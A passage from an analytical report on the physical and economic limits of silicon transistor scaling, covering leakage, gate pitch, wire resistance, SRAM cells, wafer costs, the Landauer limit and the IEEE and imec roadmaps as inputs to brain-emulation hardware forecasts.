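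That worked until the insulator became so thin that electrons leaked through it. Electrons can cross a barrier they lack the energy to climb, an effect called quantum tunnelling, which becomes exponentially more likely as the barrier gets thinner. According to The Shape of Code, leakage became significant when the insulator was about seven atoms thick. In 2007 Intel switched to an insulator based on hafnium, which gives the gate the same control with a thicker layer. The rest of the industry switched about three years later, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of the Transistor*.

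Below the 28 nm generation, a gate lying on top of a flat channel could no longer control the silicon further down. Manufacturers turned the channel into an upright fin and wrapped the gate around three of its sides, a design called a FinFET. The latest designs wrap the gate around all four sides.

Further shrinking runs into tunnelling again, this time straight through the channel from source to drain. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that with a gate shorter than about 10 nanometres, the channel has to be well under 5 nanometres thick for the gate to cut the current tenfold with less than 70 millivolts. But electrons move much more slowly through silicon that thin, as SemiAnalysis points out. The earlier leak was fixed by replacing the insulator with one containing hafnium, but this time the material that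 fails is the silicon itself.

Predictions about leakage have a mixed record. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, recall that the industry's joint roadmap in the early 2000s projected that leakage would consume most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. It didn't, and they cite a 2014 estimate that put its share below 2%. The margin for error is still small. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 graphics processor leaked 10 nanoamperes at 0.65 volts, the chip would waste 520 watts, roughly as much as it is designed to use in total.

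### Fitting everything into one gate pitch

Even a transistor that doesn't leak needs connections, and those take up room. Along a row of transistors, each gate pitch has to hold a gate, a metal contact that carries current to the source or drain, and an insulating wall, called a spacer, on each side of the gate:

$$\text{gate pitch} = \text{gate length} + \text{contact width} + 2 \times \text{spacer thickness}$$

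The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020), published by the engineers' professional body IEEE, forecasts that gate length will stop shrinking at about 12 nanometres and gate pitch at 38, around the end of this decade. The pitch has to fit the gate, a contact of about 14 nanometres and two spacers, which leaves about 6 nanometres for each spacer.

Every term in this sum is hard to reduce. A transistor with a shorter gate leaks more current. A narrower contact has higher resistance, and IEEE estimated that resistance in series with the channel was already reducing transistors' current by 40% or more. A thinner spacer brings the gate and the contact so close together that they act as an unwanted capacitor, which has to charge and discharge every time the transistor switches.

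The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC offers gate pitches of 48 and 54 nanometres in its 3 nm generation. Going from 48 to 38 would cut the pitch by 21%. Doubling the density used to take a 29% cut in both directions, so less than one of those steps remains along the row. Designers also don't always want the narrowest pitch. MediaTek chose 54 nanometres for the fast cores of its phone chip, and Ahmad and colleagues report that this gave 4.6% more performance for the same leakage.

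### Wires

A modern chip contains kilometres of wire, and Dennard and colleagues also worked out that shrinking a wire does not reduce its delay. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-sectional area. Dividing every dimension by $k$ makes the wire $k$ times shorter but its cross-section $k^2$ times smaller, so its resistance rises by a factor of $k$. Its capacitance falls by the same factor. The delay depends on the product of resistance and capacitance, so it stays the same, while the transistors at either end get $k$ times faster.

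Wires that span a fixed distance, such as the width of the chip, do worse. Their resistance rises by a factor of $k^2$ and their capacitance barely changes, so a signal takes $k^2$ times as long to arrive.

Copper conducts less well once a wire is only a few tens of nanometres wide, which this calculation ignores. That width is about as far as an electron in copper normally travels between collisions, so in a wire that narrow, electrons keep scattering off the surfaces and the boundaries between copper crystals. Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from spreading into the surrounding insulator. The lining conducts poorly and can't shrink in proportion to the wire, so it takes up a growing share of the width. By 2020 IEEE was describing wire resistance as being in an "exponential increase regime".

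Ruthenium is the leading replacement for copper because its resistance rises less as wires narrow. Wong and colleagues report that Samsung cut the resistance of very fine ruthenium lines by 46% by getting nearly all the crystals to grow in the same orientation. In Samsung's simulations, that reduced the delay from wiring by 26%. The Belgian research centre imec has built two layers of ruthenium wiring with lines 16 nanometres apart, centre to centre, and more than 80% of it worked. Both are laboratory results. They recover some of the lost performance, but resistance will keep rising as wires get narrower.

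Sending signals along wires takes energy as well as time. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed in decades, so the energy per signal falls only if the voltage does. Ho and colleagues put the energy of a 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is $10^{-15}$ joules) and the energy of sending one bit across the chip at about 600 femtojoules. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5,000 femtojoules. On these figures, moving numbers can easily use more energy than calculating with them.

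### Memory cells

One way to avoid moving data long distances is to keep it on the processor chip in SRAM (static random-access memory), which normally stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. An emulated brain would need quick access to an enormous amount of data, so the size of these cells matters as much for emulation as the size of the logic circuits.

TSMC's densest cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in its 5 nm generation. According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022), one version of the 3 nm process shrank the cell by 5%, but the version most customers were expected to use went back to 0.021. TSMC claimed that overall transistor density improved by 60% to 70% for the same processes.

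Sources disagree on whether the 2 nm generation revived memory scaling. TSMC's *Memory*, a summary of its research, reports that the 2 nm cell again measures 0.021 square micrometres and that memory density is 1.1 times that of the previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* listed a smaller cell of 0.0175 square micrometres and described a major breakthrough, but TSMC's figures don't support this. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* explains that the density gain came from the circuits around the cells. Such gains can't continue for long, because those circuits are only part of the memory.

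Figures that MediaTek presented in 2026 show a similar pattern for other types of cell. From the 5 nm to the 2 nm generation, the area of logic fell by 40%. A faster cell with eight transistors shrank by 18%, and the high-current version of the six-transistor cell by 2%. MediaTek also presented a new cell that follows the ordinary layout rules for logic and, despite having ten transistors, is 22% to 63% denser than the standard eight-transistor cell.

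WikiChip Fuse works through what stalled cells do to a whole chip, using an imaginary one with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in memory:

| Generation | Chip area (mm²) | Memory area (mm²) | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 255 | 45 | 18% |
| 5 nm | 56 | 12.6 | 22% |
| 3 nm | 44 | 12.6 | 29% |

If the cells never shrink again, this chip can't get smaller than 12.6 square millimetres, even if the logic shrinks to nothing. That would be a further reduction of at most 3.5-fold, or less than two doublings of density.

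### The price of a transistor

Moore was writing about cost in 1965, and cost may be the most important obstacle. Each generation needs more processing steps and more expensive machines. The consultancy Simon-Kucher expects lithography machines, which print the patterns on the wafer, to cost more than $700 million each in the early 2030s. It counts a dozen companies making leading-edge chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026.

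This shows in the price customers pay for a wafer. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts that price at under $5,000 ten years ago, $18,000 to $20,000 for the 3 nm generation and about $30,000 for 2 nm. TSMC is reportedly considering charging up to $45,000 for A16, the next generation.

Sources agree that wafers have become more expensive, but disagree about when, or whether, this began to outweigh the extra transistors on each wafer. Fudzilla's *TSMC hikes wafer prices and kills cheap transistors* (2025) describes 2 nm as the first major generation in which the cost per transistor rises, which implies that it was still falling until then. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, agrees that the cost per transistor now rises, but argues that it had already been nearly flat for years. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields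 reportedly hit 90%*, cites an analysis according to which it hasn't fallen for over a decade.

A rough calculation suggests that these accounts are closer than they sound. Suppose the $5,000 wafer was a 16 nm one. WikiChip Fuse's imaginary chip gives the gain in density from 16 nm to 3 nm, and TSMC quotes a further gain of at least 15% for 2 nm:

| Generation | Wafer price | Density (16 nm = 1) | Cost per transistor (16 nm = 1) |
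|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | $5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 nm | $20,000 | 5.8 | 0.69 |
| 2 nm | $30,000 | 6.7 | 0.90 |

The cost per transistor fell by about 30% over several generations, then rose most of the way back in a single generation. The net fall over the decade is about 10%, which is within the margin of error of these rough figures. Farmer and Lafond measured an older trend of a 39% fall each year, which would have made transistors about 150 times cheaper over the same period.

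This may be too gloomy, because these are reported prices, not costs. TSMC took more than 70% of contract chipmakers' worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to Fudzilla, so some of the increase may be profit margin, which competition could reduce. The prices are also not adjusted for inflation, and the cost per working chip usually falls as the manufacturer learns to avoid defects in a new process. In a 2022 speech reported by Singer, Luc Van den hove, then head of imec, said of shrinking transistors that "it's not stopping, but it's getting harder and harder".

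IEEE's 2020 roadmap still set a target of 15% lower cost for the same chip in each new generation. To reach that target, the roadmap required wafer costs to rise by less than 30% and chip area to shrink by more than 30%. Meeting both limits exactly would lower the cost by only 9%, so the industry would have to beat at least one of them. At 2 nm it missed both, as the wafer price rose by 50% and chip area shrank by about 13%.

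A more expensive transistor can still make computing cheaper if it is fast or efficient enough. TSMC says that 2 nm chips run 15% faster than 3 nm ones or use 30% less power. But a transistor that costs 30% more and runs 15% faster makes computing about 13% more expensive before counting electricity. The hardware argument for brain emulation depends on computing getting cheaper, and at current prices the move to 2 nm achieves that only if the power savings outweigh the higher cost of the chips.

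### How far away the physical limit is

None of these obstacles is a fundamental limit on computing. The best-known candidate for one comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

at room temperature. The 16-bit operation that takes 150 femtojoules uses about 50 million times as much. That isn't quite a fair comparison, because one such operation involves many switches. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, and that typically a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at a time. That makes about $3 \times 10^{-16}$ joules per switch, or 100,000 times the Landauer limit. The MIT Technology Review analysis summarised in *Media Monitor* likewise puts today's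 chips less than six powers of ten above it.

A factor of 100,000 would be almost 17 more doublings of energy efficiency. Ordinary silicon chips can't achieve all of them, because a switch working at the Landauer limit would be too unreliable to use. Random thermal motion carries an electron over an energy barrier of height $E$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-E/k_BT}$, which is one half at the Landauer limit and $2^{-n}$ at $n$ times the limit. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, barriers of 40 times the limit would still allow about 70 million errors a second. At 100 times the limit, there would be about one error every 500 years.

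Reliability therefore accounts for about two of the five powers of ten, and the wires account for some of the rest. Ho and colleagues added up the minimum energy for switching, wiring and leakage in a chip that works with 4-bit numbers and is designed purely for efficiency. Their central estimate is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 processors. They left out reversible computing because it would require a different kind of circuit. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply to it.

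They also quote a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of recent graphics processors. At that rate, the 200-fold improvement would be complete after about 21 years, in the mid-2040s. They aimed only to be accurate to within a factor of ten, and an error that large would make the date nine years earlier or later.

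## What the IEEE roadmap said about the end of scaling

Physics leaves plenty of room for better chips, but how much of it engineers will use, and when, is a separate question. The chip industry has published roadmaps since 1992, and they now forecast about 15 years ahead. Since 2016, IEEE has published them as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). Successive roadmaps have moved the expected end of ordinary shrinking from 2021 to 2024 and then to 2028, and have also raised the transistor size forecast for that date.

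### Who writes it

The first roadmaps were American, but in the late 1990s they became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). By the time of ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2011), the industry associations of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States jointly sponsored it. The last edition is dated 2015.

The work moved to IEEE in May 2016. Merritt (2017) reports in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* that the new group published nine white papers on 23 March 2017. These papers make up its 2016 edition, so people date the same forecasts to either 2016 or 2017. IRDS lists further editions for 2017, 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, with smaller updates in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

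IRDS's *Executive Summary* (2020) describes 13 teams, each covering one subject, under a committee with members from Europe, Japan and the United States. Nobody on the committee represents Taiwan or South Korea, where TSMC and Samsung are based, although engineers from both companies work on the teams.

"More Moore", one of the two most relevant chapters, covers ordinary logic and memory chips and sets out what they would have to achieve for power, performance, area and cost to keep improving. Its 2020 team had a chair from Huawei, five members from TSMC and three from Samsung, but none from Intel.

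The "Beyond CMOS" chapter covers devices that might one day supplement or replace the silicon transistor. ITRS's *Beyond CMOS* (2015) presented the chapter as a bridge to whatever follows CMOS. IRDS (2024) says its purpose is to survey such devices, judge how mature they are and identify what keeps the industry from considering them an acceptable risk. A device can therefore appear there for years without anyone forecasting that it will reach production.

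### Targets, forecasts and red cells

The roadmap's tables have a row for each requirement and a column for each year of production. In the ITRS tables, the colour of a cell showed how close the industry was to meeting the requirement. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one that would work in a factory, and red meant that nobody knew of one. Red cells often filled most of the column for a later year, and engineers called this the "red brick wall".

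A number in a red cell is therefore the value the industry would need to reach to stay on trend, not an ordinary prediction. The red means that nobody knows how to reach that value, a warning that is easily lost when someone copies the number into a graph.

Even the other cells are partly targets. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) says that its tables describe one scenario in which the chips meet their targets, that other combinations of values could also meet them, and that companies' actual paths would vary considerably. In other words, the team started with the result it wanted and looked for transistor dimensions, voltages and materials that would produce it.

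Agreement between two editions is weak evidence if one team copied from the other, as may have happened with the figures for the resistance in series with the transistor's channel. The 2015 team required contacts and materials to improve by 15% with each generation, instead of calculating the resistance from the structure of the device. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020), the chapter that puts the limit for gate pitch at 38 nanometres, still assumed 15% per generation. The editions of 2015, 2016 and 2020 also all stated, in nearly the same words, that this resistance reduced the current in "current technologies" by 40% or more. Either contacts improved only fast enough to keep the loss the same, or nobody updated the sentence.

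The 2020 chapter is unusually helpful because it gives forecasts next to its targets. The targets themselves had already become much less ambitious:

| Change per generation | Target, 2015 edition | Target, 2016 edition | Target, 2020 edition | Average forecast, 2020 to 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 30% faster | Over 30% faster | Over 15% faster | 1% slower |
| Energy per switch | Over 50% less | Over 50% less | Over 30% less | 11% less |
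| Chip area | Over 50% less | Over 50% less | Over 30% less | 28% less |
| Cost of the same chip | 35–40% less | 30–35% less | 15% less | None given |

The IEEE roadmap forecast speed gains of 6% per generation until 2025, followed by losses. This forecast is for circuits including their wiring, which causes most of the delay. Area is the only measure that comes close to its target.

The six generations from 2020 to 2034 span five steps. If area falls by 28% at each step, density rises about fivefold in 14 years, which is one doubling every six years. Doubling every two years would increase density 128-fold over the same period.

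The energy forecast is worse. Five successive 11% reductions in energy per switch compound to 44%, so a chip that can't get rid of any more heat per unit of area could perform only 1.8 times as many switches per second in that area. The team also concluded that a chip that could run at 2.9 GHz in 2034 would have to average 0.8 GHz to keep its power density constant.

At their recent pace of improvement, graphics processors would become about 36 times as energy-efficient over the same period. If the roadmap is right about transistors, nearly all of that gain would have to come from better chip design or from changes in the kind of arithmetic the chips do.

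### How the end date moved

The ITRS forecasts became more pessimistic shortly before the roadmap ended. The team began using detailed simulations from Purdue University for the 2013 edition. These simulations showed the current through a transistor rising for only a few more years and then falling, partly because of lower voltages and partly because electrons would tunnel through channels shorter than 10 nanometres. According to SemiWiki, the forecast for gate length worsened between the 2013 and 2015 editions, and the 2015 edition showed gates no longer shrinking after 2021. Shorter gates would still be possible, but their cost would be hard to justify. HPCwire summarised the last ITRS as predicting an "economic wall" in 2021.

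That edition forecast that the FinFET would last two or three more generations, until the end of 2020, and that the industry would then need gate-all-around transistors. It also forecast that after 2030, shrinking any conventional transistor further would be ineffective, very costly or both.

IRDS's *More Moore* (2016), a white paper of March 2017, moved the end of shrinking to about 2024. Until then, smaller dimensions would keep reducing chip costs. Channel length would level off at about 12 nanometres and gate pitch at 24, with 11 nanometres for the contact.

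Those three numbers don't fit together in an ordinary transistor. After the gate and the contact, each of the two spacers would get

$$\frac{24 - 12 - 11}{2} = 0.5 \text{ nanometres}$$

which is about two atoms. The forecast makes sense only if the transistor stands upright, because its gate length then runs vertically and takes up no room along the row. The white paper did expect vertical transistors from around 2021. It described the move to them as only "potentially" necessary, yet its gate pitch seems to have depended on it.

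The 2018 edition moved the expected start of gate-all-around transistors from 2019 to 2022 and again listed vertical ones as a possible next step. HPCwire's *IEEE Releases Expansive 2018 Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2019) called some of the edition's 15-year forecasts "tenuous or directional at best", since nobody can know much about 2033.

By 2020 the main line of the forecast was horizontal again. Dimensions would stop shrinking around 2028, with no room left at all after 2031, and vertical transistors had become a possible addition for special purposes. The 2020 summary sets out the schedule:

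| Year | Industry's name for the generation | Gate pitch (nm) | Tightest metal pitch (nm) | Layers of transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 nm | 48 | 36 | 1 |
| 2022 | 3 nm | 45 | 24 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2.1 nm | 42 | 20 | 1 |
| 2028 | 1.5 nm | 40 | 16 | 1 |
| 2031 | 1.0 nm equivalent | 38 | 16 | 2 |
| 2034 | 0.7 nm equivalent | 38 | 16 | 4 |

Metal pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires in the densest layer of wiring. Multiplying the two pitches gives a rough measure of the area a transistor needs. The roadmap projects that this area will fall by a factor of 2.7 by 2028, whereas doubling density every two years would require a factor of 16. The numbers in the generation names keep falling by about 30% with each generation, even after the pitches stop shrinking. The roadmap defines a node as half the tightest metal pitch, which makes the "5 nm" generation an 18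 nm node and the "0.7 nm" generation an 8 nm node.

Between the 2016 and 2020 editions, the projected date for reaching the scaling limit moved from 2024 to 2028, but the projected reduction in gate pitch became much smaller. From a starting point of 48 nanometres, the gate pitch could be halved according to the 2016 edition, but cut by only 21% according to the 2020 edition.

Later documents again moved the expected end of scaling further into the future. According to chart titles in the IRDS's *Executive Summary* (2021), devices would keep scaling aggressively for the next five years, and metal pitch had shrunk faster than expected in 2020. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023), an editorial by the roadmap's chairman, includes a chart in which better lithography supports scaling beyond 2030. The roadmap's 2024 edition again covers a 15-year period, to the end of the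 2030s.

Each forecast depended on new technology, and the wording shows how sure the engineers were that it would arrive:

| Edition | End of ordinary shrinking | Advances called for | How confident it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS, 2015 | About 2021 | Gate-all-around transistors after 2020; channels made of germanium and similar materials later; new kinds of logic device after 2030 | Gate-all-around "will be needed"; new logic devices only "potential solutions" |
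| IRDS, 2016 | About 2024 | Gate-all-around after 2019; vertical transistors around 2021; stacked circuits and beyond-CMOS helpers after 2024 | Gate-all-around "will start"; vertical and beyond-CMOS devices "potentially" |
| IRDS, as reported by HPCwire, 2018 | No date reported | Gate-all-around after 2022, then perhaps vertical transistors | Gate-all-around "will start"; vertical "potentially" |
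| IRDS, 2020 | 2028, with no room left after 2031 | Gate-all-around as the main design by 2025; n-type and p-type transistors stacked on each other, wires without copper and sharper lithography by 2028; several layers of circuits by 2031 | Gate-all-around "expected"; stacked transistors "could" arrive in 2028 |
| Gargini, 2023 | After 2030 | Gate-all-around in 2024–25; sharper lithography | Gate-all-around "scheduled" |

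For power, the 2020 chapter lists only one solution among the challenges for 2026 to 2034, "steep-subthreshold" devices, which would switch off more sharply than the 60-millivolt limit allows. According to the chapter, most of the candidates are too slow to match CMOS at normal voltages, so designers would have to compensate by running many of them in parallel. The chapter gives no reason to think that a suitable device will be invented in time.

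### How Moore's Law could continue "unabated"

The fourth highlight listed at the start of the 2020 summary reads "Moore's Law continues unabated". According to the eighth, printed lines and the spaces between them will reach their final limit of 7 to 8 nanometres by the end of the decade. The More Moore chapter gives the same limit as a metal pitch of 16 nanometres, which is an 8-nanometre wire plus an 8-nanometre gap.

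The two statements are compatible because the limit applies to the size of features, while Moore's Law is about the number of components on a chip. The summary lists clever circuits, finer features and larger chips as the foundations of Moore's Law, the same three factors that Moore identified in 1975. If features cannot get any finer, the number of components can still grow in other ways. For example, according to the ninth highlight, chips built in layers should increase "functionality at historical rates for at least 10 more years".

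Memory makers had already shown that this can work. When it became too expensive to print smaller flash memory cells, they stacked the cells instead, and by 2020 they were shipping chips with more than 100 layers. Logic is harder to stack because its transistors switch far more often, which produces more heat that has to be removed. According to the 2020 chapter, placing layers of transistors between layers of wiring also makes a wafer much more expensive and adds steps at which a defect can ruin it.

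The ninth highlight makes a claim about "functionality", which has no unit. The More Moore team projects that chip density will rise about fivefold by 2034, including the gains from extra layers. To keep doubling the number of components every two years, manufacturers would also have to put about 25 times as much silicon into each product. They may well do some of this by joining several chips in one package, but the buyer has to pay for all of the silicon and cool it. The claim about functionality therefore can't be used to predict how much computing a dollar will buy in 2034.

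"Unabated" is doubtful even as a description of the past. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, a paper on how the ITRS adjusted its models for the 2013 edition, compared those models with data from chip factories and studies of dismantled chips. It found a "scaling gap" since 2008, in which density no longer doubled with each generation. ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) discussed what the "future resumption" of Moore's Law scaling would require.

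The roadmap's optimistic tone was not new. HPCwire reports that the last ITRS defended Moore's Law against premature claims that it had ended, even though the same edition forecast that scaling would hit an economic limit in 2021. The summaries cover the whole roadmap and count every way of making chips more useful. The More Moore team's numbers are a better guide for a hardware forecast, because that team has to fit a gate, a contact and two spacers into a given number of nanometres.

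### The forecasts against the chips of 2026

Some of the roadmap's dates have now passed, so we can compare them with what manufacturers did:

| Forecast | Edition | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors after 2019 or 2020 | 2015 and 2016 | Samsung began in 2022 and TSMC in late 2025 |
| Gate-all-around as the main design by 2025 | 2020 | About right |
| Vertical transistors around 2021 | 2016 | None in leading processors |
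| Gate pitch falls to 24 nm by about 2024 | 2016 | 48 nm in TSMC's 3 nm generation |
| Gate pitch of 45 nm in 2022 | 2020 | 48 nm in the same generation |
| Area falls 20% per generation before 2025 | 2020 | 21% from 5 nm to 3 nm, for WikiChip Fuse's imaginary chip |
| Shrinking makes chips cheaper until 2024 | 2016 | Cost per transistor seems to have risen with the 2 nm generation |

The largest error is the forecast gate pitch of 24 nanometres, which was too small by a factor of two. Laboratory devices also had much larger pitches. Intel (2023) demonstrated n-type and p-type transistors stacked on each other at a gate pitch of 60 nanometres, and Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC built a simple circuit of this kind at 48 nanometres. The 2020 edition forecasts that such transistors will enter production in 2028 at a pitch of 40 nanometres, so the pitch would have to shrink and the technology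 become ready for mass production within about two years.

The 2016 edition correctly forecast that shrinking transistors would stop making chips cheaper after 2024. On rough figures, the cost per transistor rose at the next generation, which reached production in late 2025. The edition was far too optimistic about the savings before then. Its target was to make the same chip 30% to 35% cheaper with each generation, but wafer prices suggest that the cost per transistor fell by about 30% over all the generations from 16 nm to 3 nm combined.

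The economic limit predicted for 2021 is harder to assess. Leading manufacturers kept shrinking transistors after that date and customers kept buying the chips, so in that sense the prediction was wrong. But some analysts think the cost per transistor had stopped falling long before, which would mean the industry had reached the limit several years before the ITRS predicted it would.

The 2020 edition has been more accurate so far. Its gate pitch for 2022 was off by only 3 nanometres and its forecast for area was nearly exact, although TSMC's move to 2 nm then reduced the area by only about 13%. Its forecasts covered a shorter period and concerned chips that companies were already developing, whereas the 24-nanometre forecast looked seven years ahead and relied on a type of transistor that nobody was making. Two editions are too few to estimate how fast errors grow, but the larger error in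 the longer forecast fits what Farmer and Lafond found for technologies in general.

Some of the errors were pessimistic. The 2016 and 2020 editions considered 128 layers of flash memory achievable and 192 or 256 only possible, but manufacturers have since gone beyond 300. The 2015 ITRS acknowledges that the first stacked flash memories had large cells and many layers, contrary to its 2011 projection. This design reached the same storage capacity more cheaply than the one in the roadmap, but an outsider who tracked only cell size would have taken it for a failure.

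### Evidence about the future or a plan for it

According to the description at the front of Gargini's editorial, the IRDS is "a set of predictions" intended to help researchers, manufacturers and suppliers coordinate their work. The roadmap has always been meant both to predict and to coordinate, which makes it hard to know what a correct forecast proves.

The IRDS gives most prominence to a forecast from 1998. The insulator under the gate was about to become too thin, so the ITRS called for silicon stretched to let electrons move faster, a new insulator with a metal gate, and the FinFET. All three reached production, in 2003, 2007 and 2011. The ITRS was addressing the companies and laboratories that would do the work, so being right up to 13 years ahead is less remarkable than it would be for an outside observer. Gargini describes the changes as goals that the roadmap set, and credits nanotechnology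 programmes with supporting them. The success shows that the industry could solve a problem it had agreed on, but it doesn't show much skill at prediction. The IRDS also chose this example itself, rather than the forecast of vertical transistors by 2021, which was wrong.

A warning can also turn out to be wrong because people act on it. The ITRS's forecast about leakage in the early 2000s may have been wrong because chipmakers took the problem seriously and changed the insulator. The same could happen with the current warning about power after 2026, so a bleak entry in the roadmap doesn't prove that progress will stop there.

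Chipmakers' employees have little to gain from announcing that their product will stop improving, which is some reason to give the pessimistic forecasts extra weight. But a forecast of trouble also helps justify research funding. Gargini's editorial includes the roadmap group's February 2023 proposals for the US government and industry to share the cost of building prototypes, and reports that the government's planned semiconductor centre adopted the group's suggestions for its structure. Each edition of the roadmap also states that it was prepared without regard to the commercial side of individual products, so it can show that a denser chip is possible without showing that it would be profitable.

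The roadmap may also be losing influence over the industry. Suppliers had more need of a common schedule when a dozen companies made leading-edge chips. Now only three do, and a supplier can ask each of them about its plans directly. TSMC's own schedule probably affects the chips of 2028 more than anything IEEE publishes. If fewer companies followed the roadmap, it would become less self-fulfilling and more like an ordinary forecast, written by well-informed people who may not be free to share everything they know.

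The roadmap is still good evidence for the next generation or two, because the people who write it know what is in development. Its later columns are better read as a list of conditions. The 2020 edition's projections for 2034 depend on five advances: sharper lithography, wires without copper, new channel materials, transistors stacked in pairs, and then whole circuits stacked in layers. If each had an independent 80% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all five doing so would be 33%. The real odds could be better, since engineers sometimes find a substitute, as they did with flash memory. Still, brain emulation forecasts that use the roadmap to support a trend line, as Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report did with the ITRS, depend on all of these conditions.

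## New transistor structures and lithography needed to extend silicon

A newer list of conditions came out in May 2026 from imec, the Belgian research centre where rivals such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung work on future processes together. Its roadmap for logic chips runs to about 2041 and gives dimensions for most of that period, so we can calculate how fast imec expects density to grow.

### What imec expects by 2038

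Designers usually build circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple logical operation, arranged in rows. All the cells in a row have the same height, and a cell's width depends on the gate pitch, so multiplying gate pitch by cell height gives a rough measure of the area logic takes up. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists both dimensions for each node. The "A" in the node names stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 means "1.4 nm".

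| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Wiring tracks per cell | Area (nm²) | Density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 6,336 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 4,116 | 1.54 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 3,360 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2,688 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 1,950 | 3.25 |

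Density rises 3.25-fold in 12 years, which gives a doubling time of

$$12 \times \frac{\log 2}{\log 3.25} \approx 7 \text{ years}$$

Doubling every two years would multiply density by 64 over the same period. The IEEE's 2020 forecast implies a doubling every six years, slightly faster than imec's, but it counts extra layers of transistors.

Cell height is the number of tracks, the parallel wires that fit across a cell, times the distance between them. At N2 that is 6 × 22 nanometres. At A3 it is 3 × about 17. The gain therefore has three parts:

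$$3.25 \approx \underbrace{1.23}_{\text{gate pitch}} \times \underbrace{1.32}_{\text{wire pitch}} \times \underbrace{2}_{\text{fewer tracks}}$$

More than half of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from halving the number of tracks. It is hard to see how anyone could halve it again, because wires still have to reach a cell's inputs and output.

The measure covers only logic, not memory cells, and doesn't account for speed or price. It also counts a single layer of logic, although imec expects designers to start stacking layers after 2030. Two full layers by 2038 would make the gain 6.5-fold and cut the doubling time to 4.4 years. Doubling every two years would take about 20 layers. Each layer adds to the manufacturing cost, so stacking raises the number of transistors per unit area more than the number per dollar.

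Imec's starting figure, for N2, is also smaller than at least one company's current process achieves. Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and, in its densest version, a cell height of 160 nanometres. Multiplying the two gives 8,000 square nanometres, 26% more than imec's figure.

### How the dates have moved

Imec pushed back the A2 node on its roadmap by about five years between 2022 and 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* reports that the 2022 version put N2 in 2024, A7 around 2030 and A2, the last node, in 2036. In February 2023 imec repeated the date for A2 and promised a new node every two to two and a half years. *CMOS goes 3D* (Van Gerven, 2024) gave the same date for A2 in June 2024. The May 2026 version puts A2 around 2041, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026).

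In 2022, then, A2 was 14 years away, and in 2026 it is 15 years away.

Two of the five years of delay come from N2, which imec now dates to 2026. The other three come from a slower pace, because the six steps from N2 to A2 were scheduled to take 12 years and are now scheduled to take 15. If the schedule stretched by the same proportion again, A3 would arrive in 2041 and the doubling time would be 8.8 years. One revision is weak evidence that another will follow, but Farmer and Lafond found that setbacks in technology tend to persist, and imec's schedule doesn't recover any of the delay.

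Even the near-term dates look slightly early. TSMC plans to start mass production of A14 late in 2028, so Tom's Hardware expects production to ramp up in 2029. Chipmakers now leave about three years between full generations and fill the gap with improved versions, such as TSMC's A13, which SemiWiki reports is a direct shrink of A14.

### Gate-all-around transistors

The first structure on the roadmap, the gate-all-around transistor, is already on sale. As a FinFET shrinks, the one side of its fin without a gate becomes harder to control. Taller fins carry more current but are fragile. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, with the gate wrapped around each one. Manufacturers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch the silicon-germanium away, and fill the gaps with the gate.

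According to More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026), the sheets may be only 5 nanometres thick, or about 15 atoms, and are often 20 to 40 nanometres wide. Designers can make the sheets wider to carry more current or narrower to save power, whereas with a FinFET they could only add or remove whole fins.

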